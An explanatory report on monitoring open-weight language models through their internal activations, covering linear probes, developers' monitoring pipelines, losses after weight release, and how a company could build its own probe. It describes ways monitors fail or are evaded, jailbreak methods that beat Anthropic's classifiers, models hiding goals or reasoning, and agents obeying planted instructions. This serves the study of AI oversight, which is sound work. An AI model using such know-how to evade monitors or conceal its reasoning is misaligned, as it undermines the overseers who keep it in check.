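# Who can monitor an open-weight AI model's internal states after release

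## What is internal-state monitoring, and who has access to a model's internals?

Internal-state monitoring means reading the numbers that an AI model computes while it runs, to catch risky behaviour. Most monitors instead read text, including what a person typed, what the model answered and which tools it called. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines a system as monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have. A model's internal numbers are part of that other evidence. Whether anyone can read them depends on who runs the model, which could be almost anyone once the developer has published it.

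### Weights, activations and the linear probe

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the vectors using weights, which are numbers fixed during training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model or change it. The vectors that the layers compute are called activations and, unlike the weights, differ for every text. Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, has roughly 70 billion weights arranged in 80 layers, and each layer produces a new vector of several thousand numbers for each token.

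Activations are rich in information but opaque to a human reader, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A probe is a small classifier that takes little compute and detects a single property from activations, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model's last statement was false.

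The commonest kind is the linear probe. Write h for the activation vector at one layer and one token, w for a list of coefficients of the same length, and b for a constant. Then:

score = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The product w · h means multiplying each number in h by its counterpart in w and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Whoever operates the monitor picks a threshold, and the monitor raises a flag when the score is above it.

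Suppose activations had only three numbers. Let w = (1.2, −0.4, 0.8) and b = −1. One text produces h = (2, −1, 0.5). The products are 2.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 3.2. Adding b gives 2.2, and the sigmoid of 2.2 gives a score of about 0.90. A second text produces h = (0.5, 1, 0.5). Its products add up to 0.6, adding b gives −0.4, and the score is about 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags only the first text, and with a threshold of 0.95 it flags neither.

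The coefficients w and b come from labelled examples. Someone collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs them all through the model, and records the activations. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the coefficients that raise scores for the first group and lower them for the second. The model's own weights do not change. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) fits its probes this way and chooses which layer to read by comparing candidate layers on examples held back from the fitting.

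Most of the work in building a probe is preparing the examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which serious harm might follow. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and then write queries for each in different tones, lengths and languages. Their first examples relied too heavily on words that gave away the label. To keep the probe from just learning vocabulary, they removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort. They also removed examples whose label was doubtful. They took activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B and tried several ways of combining them across the tokens in a conversation. Averaging over all the tokens worked fairly well, a learned weighting worked slightly better, and using only the last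 token worked poorly.

### How accurate is a probe?

Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither figure means much without the other. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

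Papers tend to lead with AUC, which can overstate how well a probe would work in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. The same probe caught 56.8% of cases at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, including many with false-positive rates that no operator could accept, and a busy service has to use a strict threshold.

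The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best text-reading model they tried caught 55%. In a service with a million conversations a day, a thousand of them high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of those and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 24 would be right. That is too inaccurate to justify cutting users off. The probe might work as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a slower and better monitor, which is the use McKenzie and colleagues propose.

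A probe's threshold also depends on the data used to set it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful in a fresh set. Anyone who uses someone else's probe therefore has to measure false positives on their own traffic.

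### Reading text instead

An output classifier is a separate model that judges only the monitored model's input or output text. It needs no access to internals, so it works on any model whose text the operator can see. It also has to process all of that text itself, which takes computing power and adds delay. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that it needs about a million times less computing power than text monitors that performed comparably. Lower computing requirements also drew the closed developers to probes, Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) and Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). *Activation Monitoring* found that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors, so running both may catch errors that one alone would miss.

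The other main approach is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This can reveal an intention before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by a group that included several researchers from the leading AI companies, recommended the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. Evidence from late 2026 supports the concern about fragility. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) used two rough proxies, how much a model can do without written reasoning and how far it can control what it writes in its reasoning, and concluded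 that models will become harder to monitor this way as they scale. At the UK institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Some misbehaviour may never show in text, such as a lie about a hidden goal or a model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in the internals of Claude Opus 4.6. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group FAR.AI, demonstrates this with two specially trained models that both deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is true for one model and a lie for the other. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a reader who doesn't know which model is which can only guess.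 A probe on the activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

That result required a more complex probe than a linear one and 163,016 training transcripts, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that an earlier team had found probes ineffective in the same setting. On sabotage that does leave traces in an agent's actions, the probes reached an AUC of 0.987, only slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read the actions without the reasoning. So the case for reading internals is mostly that it takes little compute and can detect things that don't appear in a model's text. For misuse that anyone could recognise from the transcript, a text classifier may do just as well.

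### Open-weight release and the parties after it

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives a more exact definition, which requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. These are enough to compute the model's activations. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. They also stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo a release.

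Many parties handle the model after release. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps the chain from chip makers to an app's end users. Six parties matter for monitoring.

| Party | What it does | Can it read activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Only on its own machines |
| Modifier | Changes the weights and uses or republishes the result | Yes, on any copy it runs |
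| Host | Runs open-weight models on its own computers and sells access | Yes, for the requests it serves |
| Deployer | Uses a model in its own product or work | Yes if it runs the model itself; through a host, only if the host provides them |
| Individual user | Runs a copy at home, or types into someone else's product | Yes at home, no in the product |
| Outside researcher | Studies the model independently of the developer | Yes on its own copy, but not for other people's use |

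One company can fill several of these roles. Srikumar and colleagues give Hugging Face as an example of a platform that both shares model files and runs models for people. Sharing a file generates no activations, so a site that only distributes weights has no internal states to monitor.

People can modify a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples to change its weights or add to them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes as very convenient to share. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that the model fits on smaller hardware. All three methods can alter the activations that a probe reads.

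### The machine that runs the model

The machine that runs a model computes its activations, and ordinary software discards them moments later. Whoever controls that machine decides whether anyone reads them, stores them or sends them elsewhere. Training the model does not let the developer see what happens on someone else's computer.

Contracts don't change this, though they can arrange for access. A company that builds a product on somebody else's hosted model typically holds the prompts, the logs and the record of tool calls. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes this as grey-box access, one level below access to the internals. (The labels vary. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access includes a limited view of activations.) The company needs the owner's help to see a closed model's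 internals, but if the model is open-weight, it can download the same weights, rent a machine and run the saved conversation through the model again. This gives very nearly the same activations, provided that the company has the whole text, including any instructions the host added, and that the host really was running those weights. It requires a second run of the model and happens too late to block anything.

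### Able to monitor, willing to, obliged to

The people who can read a model's activations are often not the people who want to or have a duty to. Somebody who runs a model at home to write fraudulent emails has complete access to its internals but no reason to install a probe that would catch him. If the model came with one, he could leave it switched off. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model itself can trivially disable safety tools external to it. A hospital that uses the same model through a host has good reason to want a monitor but no access to the activations it would run on. The developer may care about its reputation but cannot see the activations of copies that others run.

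A duty to monitor comes from a law, a contract or a licence, and it may fall on a party without the access to carry it out. Srikumar and colleagues warn that responsibilities can go unmet when the actors along the chain differ in incentives, awareness and control. Tse and colleagues describe open release as moving the capacity for oversight from the original developer to the ecosystem downstream. Downloading the model gives people downstream that capacity, but it doesn't give them a motive or a duty to monitor.

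## What does a developer lose when it publishes the weights?

A developer that keeps its weights private controls the machines the model runs on, so it can read the model's activations at any time and act on what it finds. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have built monitors that do this. Their systems are a good guide to what a developer gives up when it publishes the weights.

### Monitoring on the developer's own machines

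OpenAI's system is the most extensive. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes how the company monitors its own internal traffic in layers. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. The later layers use more computing power on each case, which is practical because the probes have already cleared most of the traffic.

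OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the monitoring works. The probes run on every token the model generates. Automated investigators then examine tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power it uses to run the monitored models. Most of that presumably goes to the later stages of monitoring, since a probe adds so little.

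In August OpenAI required this monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations when the model had tools and was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the stronger GPT-6 Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model had tools. Much of this monitoring happens before release, and a developer that plans to publish its weights can do it too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate settings with separate safeguards. Publishing the weights changes only the external setting, where other people use the model.

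*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind built for that setting. They check user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with a cyberattack, which are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser degree, ordinary programming. The probes read one layer near the middle of the model. Earlier designs did badly on long prompts, partly because averaging over tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose each token in a 20-token passage scores 5, and the rest of the 10,000-token prompt scores −0.5 per token. The average is about −0.49, so the prompt looks harmless. The DeepMind team therefore tried using the score of the highest-scoring token. It selected a design that computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result, which in this example would be 5.

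*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also uses two thresholds instead of the single one in a simple monitor. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack, and anything in between goes to a language model to classify. The selected probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Referring 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. The error rate here is a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks, with false alarms on harmless prompts counting most. These results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The team acknowledges that the probes do little against an attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt until it gets through.

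Anthropic's system screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor used separate text classifiers for prompts and answers, increased computing by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a newer version, in which a linear probe screens each exchange, including the answer as the model writes it. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate text classifier. In a trial on live traffic, this version flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That figure includes correct flags, so the false-positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%.

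With the probes, the system used about one-eighth as much compute as a two-stage design without them, and about one-fortieth as much as one large classifier reading everything. Paid attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on *Constitutional Classifiers++* without finding a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of safety research, compares the two designs. Anthropic's probes read all the layers and the whole exchange, while Google DeepMind's read one layer and only the prompt. Known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried. Both systems target misuse by people, and neither deals with a model that learns during training to evade its own probe.

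### What the developer can no longer do

All of these systems depend on the developer controlling the machine that runs the model. Once someone else runs a downloaded copy, the developer loses some abilities entirely and others in part.

The developer loses all access to the activations unless whoever runs the copy chooses to help. A willing operator would only have to send the text, which the developer could run through its own copy to reproduce the activations. But operators often want to keep that text private. Tse and colleagues list sensitive data that must stay on particular premises among the reasons for running an open-weight model locally. A developer could also ship software that reports back automatically, but an operator who objected could delete it.

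This loss will grow if written reasoning keeps getting harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the GPT-6 Astra system card, in which OpenAI reports a further decline in monitorability and says it is investigating alternatives, including methods that read activations.

The developer also loses the link between a flag and an account. One request to explain a software vulnerability may mean very little, but thirty such requests from one account in a week could be preparation for an attack. A company that serves its own model can see that pattern. Tse and colleagues write that after an open release, the developer can neither detect patterns of abuse nor trace misuse to its source. Requiring people to register before they download would give the developer a list of names, but the list wouldn't show what anyone did with the model, and it would become incomplete as soon as somebody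 passed on a copy. If another company hosts the model, that company still knows which customer sent a flagged request, but the developer has no automatic access to that information.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer block or suspend use of the copies other people have. OpenAI can pause a suspicious run, and a hosted service can close an account, but a developer can do neither for a model on a stranger's computer. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that the developer can still slow the spread by halting downloads. The developer can also release a safer model and hope that people switch. Both measures may reduce the number of copies in use later, but neither stops someone who already has a copy and wants to keep using it.

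A developer that publishes a model's weights loses some of its ability to update the model's monitors. Anthropic's experience shows why monitors need updates. Attackers got past its earlier classifiers in two ways. They scattered the pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and had the model put them back together. They also had the model disguise its answer, for example by referring to chemicals as food flavourings. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. Attackers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the new system, a little under half the rate for the old one, where they found 13 in 695,000.

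A company that hosts its own model can start using a better probe for all its users at once. The developer of a downloaded model can still train and publish a better probe, but Tse and colleagues point out that updates to open-weight models work only where downstream developers choose to adopt them. People running old copies may never hear about the new probe.

The developer also loses some of its knowledge of incidents, because when the model runs elsewhere, it hears about a failure only if somebody reports it. This is probably the loss that most weakens its next model. OpenAI has described on its alignment blog how AI systems review failures across millions of conversations, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. In one case, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where the epicentre was, and the assistant answered confidently from out-of-date sources. A tester might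 not think to try that.

Customers, researchers and journalists report some failures. But these reports are a skewed sample, because someone who used the model to commit fraud won't report it. A missed flaw can also do more damage in an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few open models, an unresolved flaw can cause related failures in all of them.

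### What the developer keeps

Many developers that publish weights also sell access to the same model on their own servers. On that service, the developer has everything it would have with a closed model, including access to the activations and user accounts, and the power to suspend those accounts. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the research group Concordia AI, first gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model, then offered it more widely through its own service, and then published the weights. A developer that follows this order can watch real use before others can run the model themselves.

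After publishing the weights, a developer learns less about misuse from its own hosted service. Banned users can download the model or switch to another host, and users who expect a ban may never open an account. A drop in flags on the developer's service is therefore not evidence that misuse is falling overall.

The developer can also publish its probes with the weights. A probe's file would be tiny compared with the model because it needs only the probe's coefficients, the layer to read and a starting threshold. The developer is well placed to make a probe because it knows the model and may have collected examples of bad behaviour while testing it. But it would not see what the probe flagged on other people's machines, so it could not tell whether the threshold suited their traffic. Anyone running the model could also switch the probe off. UK AISI still considers removable safeguards worthwhile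 because they help to prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give downstream developers something to build into their products.

### Indirect signals

A developer can learn something about how downloaded copies are used without seeing them run. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of comparable closed models, because people probably attempt similar things with open ones. If a hosted service receives a wave of requests for a new type of phishing message, somebody is probably making the same requests of a downloaded model. A developer that sells no hosted access would have to get this information from companies that do, so the framework recommends shared early warnings and joint incident response.

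A developer can also learn from the modified versions that people upload to public sites. It can download them and test whether they still refuse harmful requests. It can also see which versions are popular, though download counts don't show how people use them. It can't examine versions that people keep to themselves or share privately, and those may well include the most dangerous ones.

Watermarks help trace text back to a model. A typical watermark slightly shifts the model's choice of words, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can detect. A closed developer can apply the shift on its servers each time the model picks a token. The user of a downloaded model controls that step and can leave the watermark out. The developer can try to train the pattern into the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning, editing the weights or changing how the model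 generates text can remove it. A watermark that survives shows only that a certain model probably wrote a passage, not who asked for it, and someone has to find the passage before anyone can test it.

Fingerprints identify the model itself. In one method, the developer trains the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret prompt. If a company later sells what it calls a new model, the developer can send it the secret prompt and check for the odd answer. Other methods mark the weights directly, or use a model's characteristics to infer which earlier model it came from. UK AISI compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because they are useful even though a careful person can defeat them. It thinks the main obstacle to adoption is likely to be integrating them into the sites that distribute models. The secret-prompt method requires a way to query the suspect model,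 and methods that inspect weights require a copy of them, so neither works on a model that somebody runs in private.

Fingerprints and watermarks can help an investigation after harm has occurred by establishing where a model or a text came from, whereas a probe can raise an alarm while the model is still working on a request. Tse and colleagues say their indirect monitoring techniques "do not close the visibility gap", though the techniques can bring classes of misuse to a developer's attention. That seems right, because a developer might learn from these signals that criminals are using modified copies of its model to write malware without knowing which copies they are using, how often or for whom.

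### Meta's practice

Meta has published the weights of its Llama models for years and has had to work within these limits. Tse and colleagues say that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped, and they cite Meta's own Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2 as a developer's acknowledgement of this.

Most of the safety software Meta has shipped with its open models reads text. Meta introduced Llama Guard in December 2023, a language model trained to label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe and name the type of hazard. It released Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, along with Prompt Guard, a much smaller classifier that looks for jailbreaks and for hostile instructions hidden in documents. Llama Guard 4 followed with Llama 4 in April 2025.

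An operator can put a text classifier such as Llama Guard in front of an original Llama, a heavily modified one or another company's model, which suits a developer that doesn't know what will happen to its model. But the flags go to the operator, and Meta doesn't automatically learn how often the classifier flags something, what it misses or whether anyone has turned it on.

Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.3 and of the two Llama 4 models it released in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, under its own licence. When Meta ran Llama 4 behind its assistant in WhatsApp and Instagram, it controlled the servers and could have read the model's activations. It could not read the activations of copies running on other people's servers. If Meta keeps a later model closed, it will be able to monitor that model fully, but it still won't be able to monitor the Llama models that people have already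 downloaded.

### Does open release forfeit monitoring?

Even if a developer gives up monitoring a model's internal states when it publishes the weights, businesses that run the model can do their own monitoring. *Rogue AI agents*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, argues that these businesses can train their own probes, while a business that builds an agent on a closed model has to trust the provider to watch the activations.

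The essay's author and colleagues have tried this on two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their probes read the activations just before an agent uses a tool. On examples not used in training, the probes predicted how risky the tool call was with 90.3% accuracy on the first model and 88.5% on the second. They were less accurate at predicting whether the agent needed the tool at all (75.3% and 71.4%). The author does not settle whether such probes catch failures that existing monitors miss, and acknowledges that they may partly be detecting evidence already in the text.

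Even with that caveat, the reply is a good one for a business that worries about its own agent. A closed provider decides what its probes are meant to detect. Anthropic uses them to detect help with weapons, and Google DeepMind uses them to detect help with cyberattacks. A bank may care more about whether an agent is about to change a customer's password without permission, and its provider may have no probe for that. The bank also can't check which threshold the provider uses or how often the probe is wrong. Tse and colleagues note that a closed developer can monitor usage of its service but has only a narrow view of what customers do with the model downstream.

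The reply is much weaker where the user is the danger. When someone asks Gemini for help with a cyberattack, a probe that he can't inspect or remove monitors the model's activations. If he runs an open-weight model at home, there is no such probe, and neither the developer nor anyone else can monitor his use. So "forfeits" is accurate for the developer and for deliberate misuse on private machines, but wrong for honest businesses that want to monitor their own agents. Even those businesses benefit only if they run the model themselves or rent it from a host that reads activations for them, as Baseten does with monitors from the interpretability company Goodfire.

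## Can a company that runs the model build its own monitor?

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can build a probe for it, and the computing is cheap. McKenzie and colleagues spent about $7,000 on computing for their project on high-stakes conversations, including the experiments that failed. The company will probably spend more on staff than on computing, because people have to decide what the probe should detect, find enough realistic examples and handle what it flags.

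A bank's staff might use an agent built on an open-weight model to look up balances, send emails and reset customers' passwords. The bank would want a warning before the agent does something harmful.

### Choosing a behaviour and collecting examples

A probe detects one property, so the bank has to decide in advance what to look for. McKenzie and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of work and that any risk nobody thought of will go unmonitored. The definition also has to be clear enough for two people to label the same case the same way. "High stakes" proved ambiguous, and the probes did worse on datasets where human annotators agreed less. This step requires knowledge of the bank's business and how its agent could go wrong, but not of machine learning.

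Tatsat and Shater (2026), analysts at Barclays, had to make the same choice in *Beyond the Black Box*. Their paper is the full account of the tool-need and risk probes that *Rogue AI agents* describes. They took records of multi-step tasks from an Nvidia dataset and labelled the risk using keywords for different kinds of tool. Searches and look-ups counted as low risk, writing files as medium, and sending messages, deleting accounts or running commands as high. A company can label thousands of examples this way at almost no cost. But the label ignores the circumstances, so a routine reminder and an email that sends customer records to a stranger would both count as high risk.

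A company without suitable records can have another model write training examples, as McKenzie and colleagues did. GPT-4o produced their training set in about three hours. The team tested its probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, agent tool calls and posts about mental health. The probes' average AUC was above 0.91, but they did worse than nearly all the text monitors on the mental-health posts, and the team couldn't explain why.

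Adding just 32 real labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance. With more of them, the probe outperformed Llama-3.3-70B, the best prompted text monitor in the comparison. The synthetic examples still helped when there were 256 real ones.

A company with very few examples might do better just to ask a model whether a conversation looks dangerous. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found this a reasonable approach when computing power is not a constraint, but found that probes can do substantially better with enough training data. McKenzie and colleagues got their probes to beat prompting only after they added the real conversations. They suggest that Tillman and Mossing's test was easier because the training data was closer to the test data, and that their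 own prompts were harder to beat because they had worked on them more.

### Recording activations and training the probe

The bank next runs its examples through its own copy of the model and saves the activations. For Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues did this on a rented machine with two Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Each activation vector has 8,192 numbers, so at two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 1,000-token conversation take up about 16 megabytes. If the bank averages the vectors over the conversation before saving them, that falls to about 16 kilobytes. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month.

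Collecting activations is harder with the largest models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes doing it on a model with a trillion weights, and lists as difficulties such models' size, complicated architecture, long reasoning and use of tools. If a model with 20 or 30 billion weights is enough for a bank, the bank avoids the most serious of these difficulties, and a competent machine-learning engineer can probably do the work.

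The bank also has to choose a layer, usually by trial on held-back examples. When McKenzie and colleagues did this, accuracy rose until about layer 30 of 80 and then slowly fell. Tatsat and Shater found the useful signals much later in the model. Layer 23, the last one they read, supplied 13 of the 20 features most informative about whether GPT-OSS needed a tool. The best layer seems to depend on both the model and the behaviour, so it is worth testing several.

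Training the probe is the easy part. It took McKenzie and colleagues up to two hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, once they had saved the activations. They have published their code and dataset.

Before training the probes, Tatsat and Shater passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each nonzero entry, called a feature, corresponds to something a person can recognise. The probes were less accurate on features than on raw activations. The risk probe's score fell from 94.0% to 90.3% for GPT-OSS and from 96.3% to 88.5% for Gemma. Tatsat and Shater accept the loss because an auditor can see which features produced a flag. This could be useful for Gemma, whose top features for risk concerned passwords and logins. But one of the top five for GPT-OSS was about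 motivation and overcoming challenges, which wouldn't tell an auditor much.

The accuracy figures also make the risk probe look much better than it is. Low-risk steps made up 876 of the 987 test cases for GPT-OSS, so a monitor that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8%, 1.5 points below the probe on features. For Gemma, it would have scored 86.7%. The bank needs to know how often the probe catches a high-risk step. For GPT-OSS, the probe caught 49 of 69 (71%) and wrongly rated 20 of the other 918 steps as high risk (2.2%). For Gemma, it caught 61 of 89 (69%), with a false-positive rate of 3.3%. These rates are decent for a first filter.

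The tool-need probe doesn't have this problem. About half the steps in its test needed a tool, so its 75.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS is a real improvement on guessing. The probe was most useful for catching missed tool calls. When Tatsat and Shater replayed 760 tasks, GPT-OSS failed to use a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of those failures. A bank could use the probe to catch an agent that is about to quote a balance without looking it up.

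The risk probe did badly when the tools changed. Tatsat and Shater tested it, without retraining, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use. It gave the expected risk level on 46.6% of steps for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. In one share-trading task it rated all five steps as high risk, including looking up account details. Part of the problem was fitting the new tools into the old risk levels. Even so, the bank should expect to train a probe on its own tools. It should retest the probe whenever the tools change and after fine-tuning the model, which can also make a probe inaccurate.

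### From a score to an alarm

Once the probe works, the bank has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how a probe that looks good in testing can fail at this stage.

To set a threshold, the bank needs harmless cases that the probe wasn't trained on. Suppose it has m of them, sets the threshold at their highest score, and wants no more than 5% of future harmless cases to score above it. If more than 5% would, all m cases must have come from the lower 95% of scores, which has a probability of at most 0.95^m. For m = 59, this is 4.8%, so the bank needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident of keeping to a 5% limit. By the same formula, a 1% limit takes 299. A threshold set this way may miss many harmful cases, and a larger sample would let the bank choose a lower one with the same confidence.

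The cases also have to be independent, so ten runs of the same task count as one. That is easy to overlook with agents, because a single task can produce hundreds of rows of data.

A monitor that checks an agent before every action has many chances to raise a false alarm during one task. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% over ten checks (1 − 0.95^10) and 64% over twenty. In practice the checks are rarely independent, so the real figure could be lower. The bank should still set its false-alarm limit per task, because its staff will be reviewing tasks.

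Gao tried four prediction problems, each with a monitor that combined a probe with information from the text. Gao chose thresholds meant to keep false alarms within either 5% or 10%.

| What the monitor predicts | AUC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| The model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
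| An agent will obey an instruction planted by an attacker | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| A browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | None measured |

The high-stakes row uses McKenzie and colleagues' data. The probe clearly helped at the 5% limit, where a simple monitor that used only the words caught 38% of high-stakes requests, the probe caught 50%, and the two together caught 64%. At the 10% limit, the gain from adding the probe shrank to about 8 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero.

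The attack row is closest to what the bank needs. Gao used AgentDojo, a test environment that hides hostile instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools, and made ten attempts at each task. One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, reached an AUC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but at the 5% false-alarm limit it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once. The thresholds set for the 10% limit gave false alarms on about 20% of tasks, apparently because the test tasks differed from those used to set the thresholds. The sample was small, and Gao had wanted at least 40 tasks with a successful attack. But a bank would also have few real attacks to learn from, and new kinds of task would constantly arrive.

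Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for the browser agent and so set no threshold. That seems the right decision, though a company under pressure to launch might well set one anyway.

Since the bank will use only strict thresholds, it might also train the probe for them. Gao tried this on the refusal data. The AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the probe caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced the share caught from 72% to 57%.

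### Connecting the probe to a live service

Research software such as Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library makes activations easy to get, returning them for every layer on request. But the library is slow, and companies with many users generally run models on faster serving software. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed for its open-weight model Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

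Programs that run models, such as vLLM and SGLang, normally return text. SGLang can also return activations, but sending them out of the server for every request would be wasteful. A live monitor works better as a small piece of code inside the server that copies one layer's output, scores it and passes on only the score. Both programs are open source, so an engineer can add this code. The engineer has to understand how the software groups requests and splits a large model across several chips, and may have to redo the work after an update. This step probably needs the most specialised skill.

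A probe adds negligible computing. Gao measured the delay from copying one layer's activations in a model with 7 billion weights. It was too small to measure with a single request and 0.067% with eight at once. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that the probe itself needs about 16,000 operations per token on Llama-3.3-70B. A separate text monitor with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion, which accounts for the million-fold difference they report. According to Anthropic, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic raised the cost of running the service by about 25%.

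The bank also has to choose when the probe reads the model. Tatsat and Shater averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before each action, so their probe's score is ready before the agent uses a tool. This timing matters for actions the bank may not be able to undo, such as resetting a password or sending an email.

### What should a flag trigger?

Tatsat and Shater propose four responses to a score: let the action go ahead, send it for review, run it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), or block it until a person approves. They haven't measured how well any of these would work. The sensible choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Asking an employee to confirm a password reset takes a few seconds, so the bank could tolerate many false alarms there. Locking a customer out of an account because of a probe's score would be much harder to justify.

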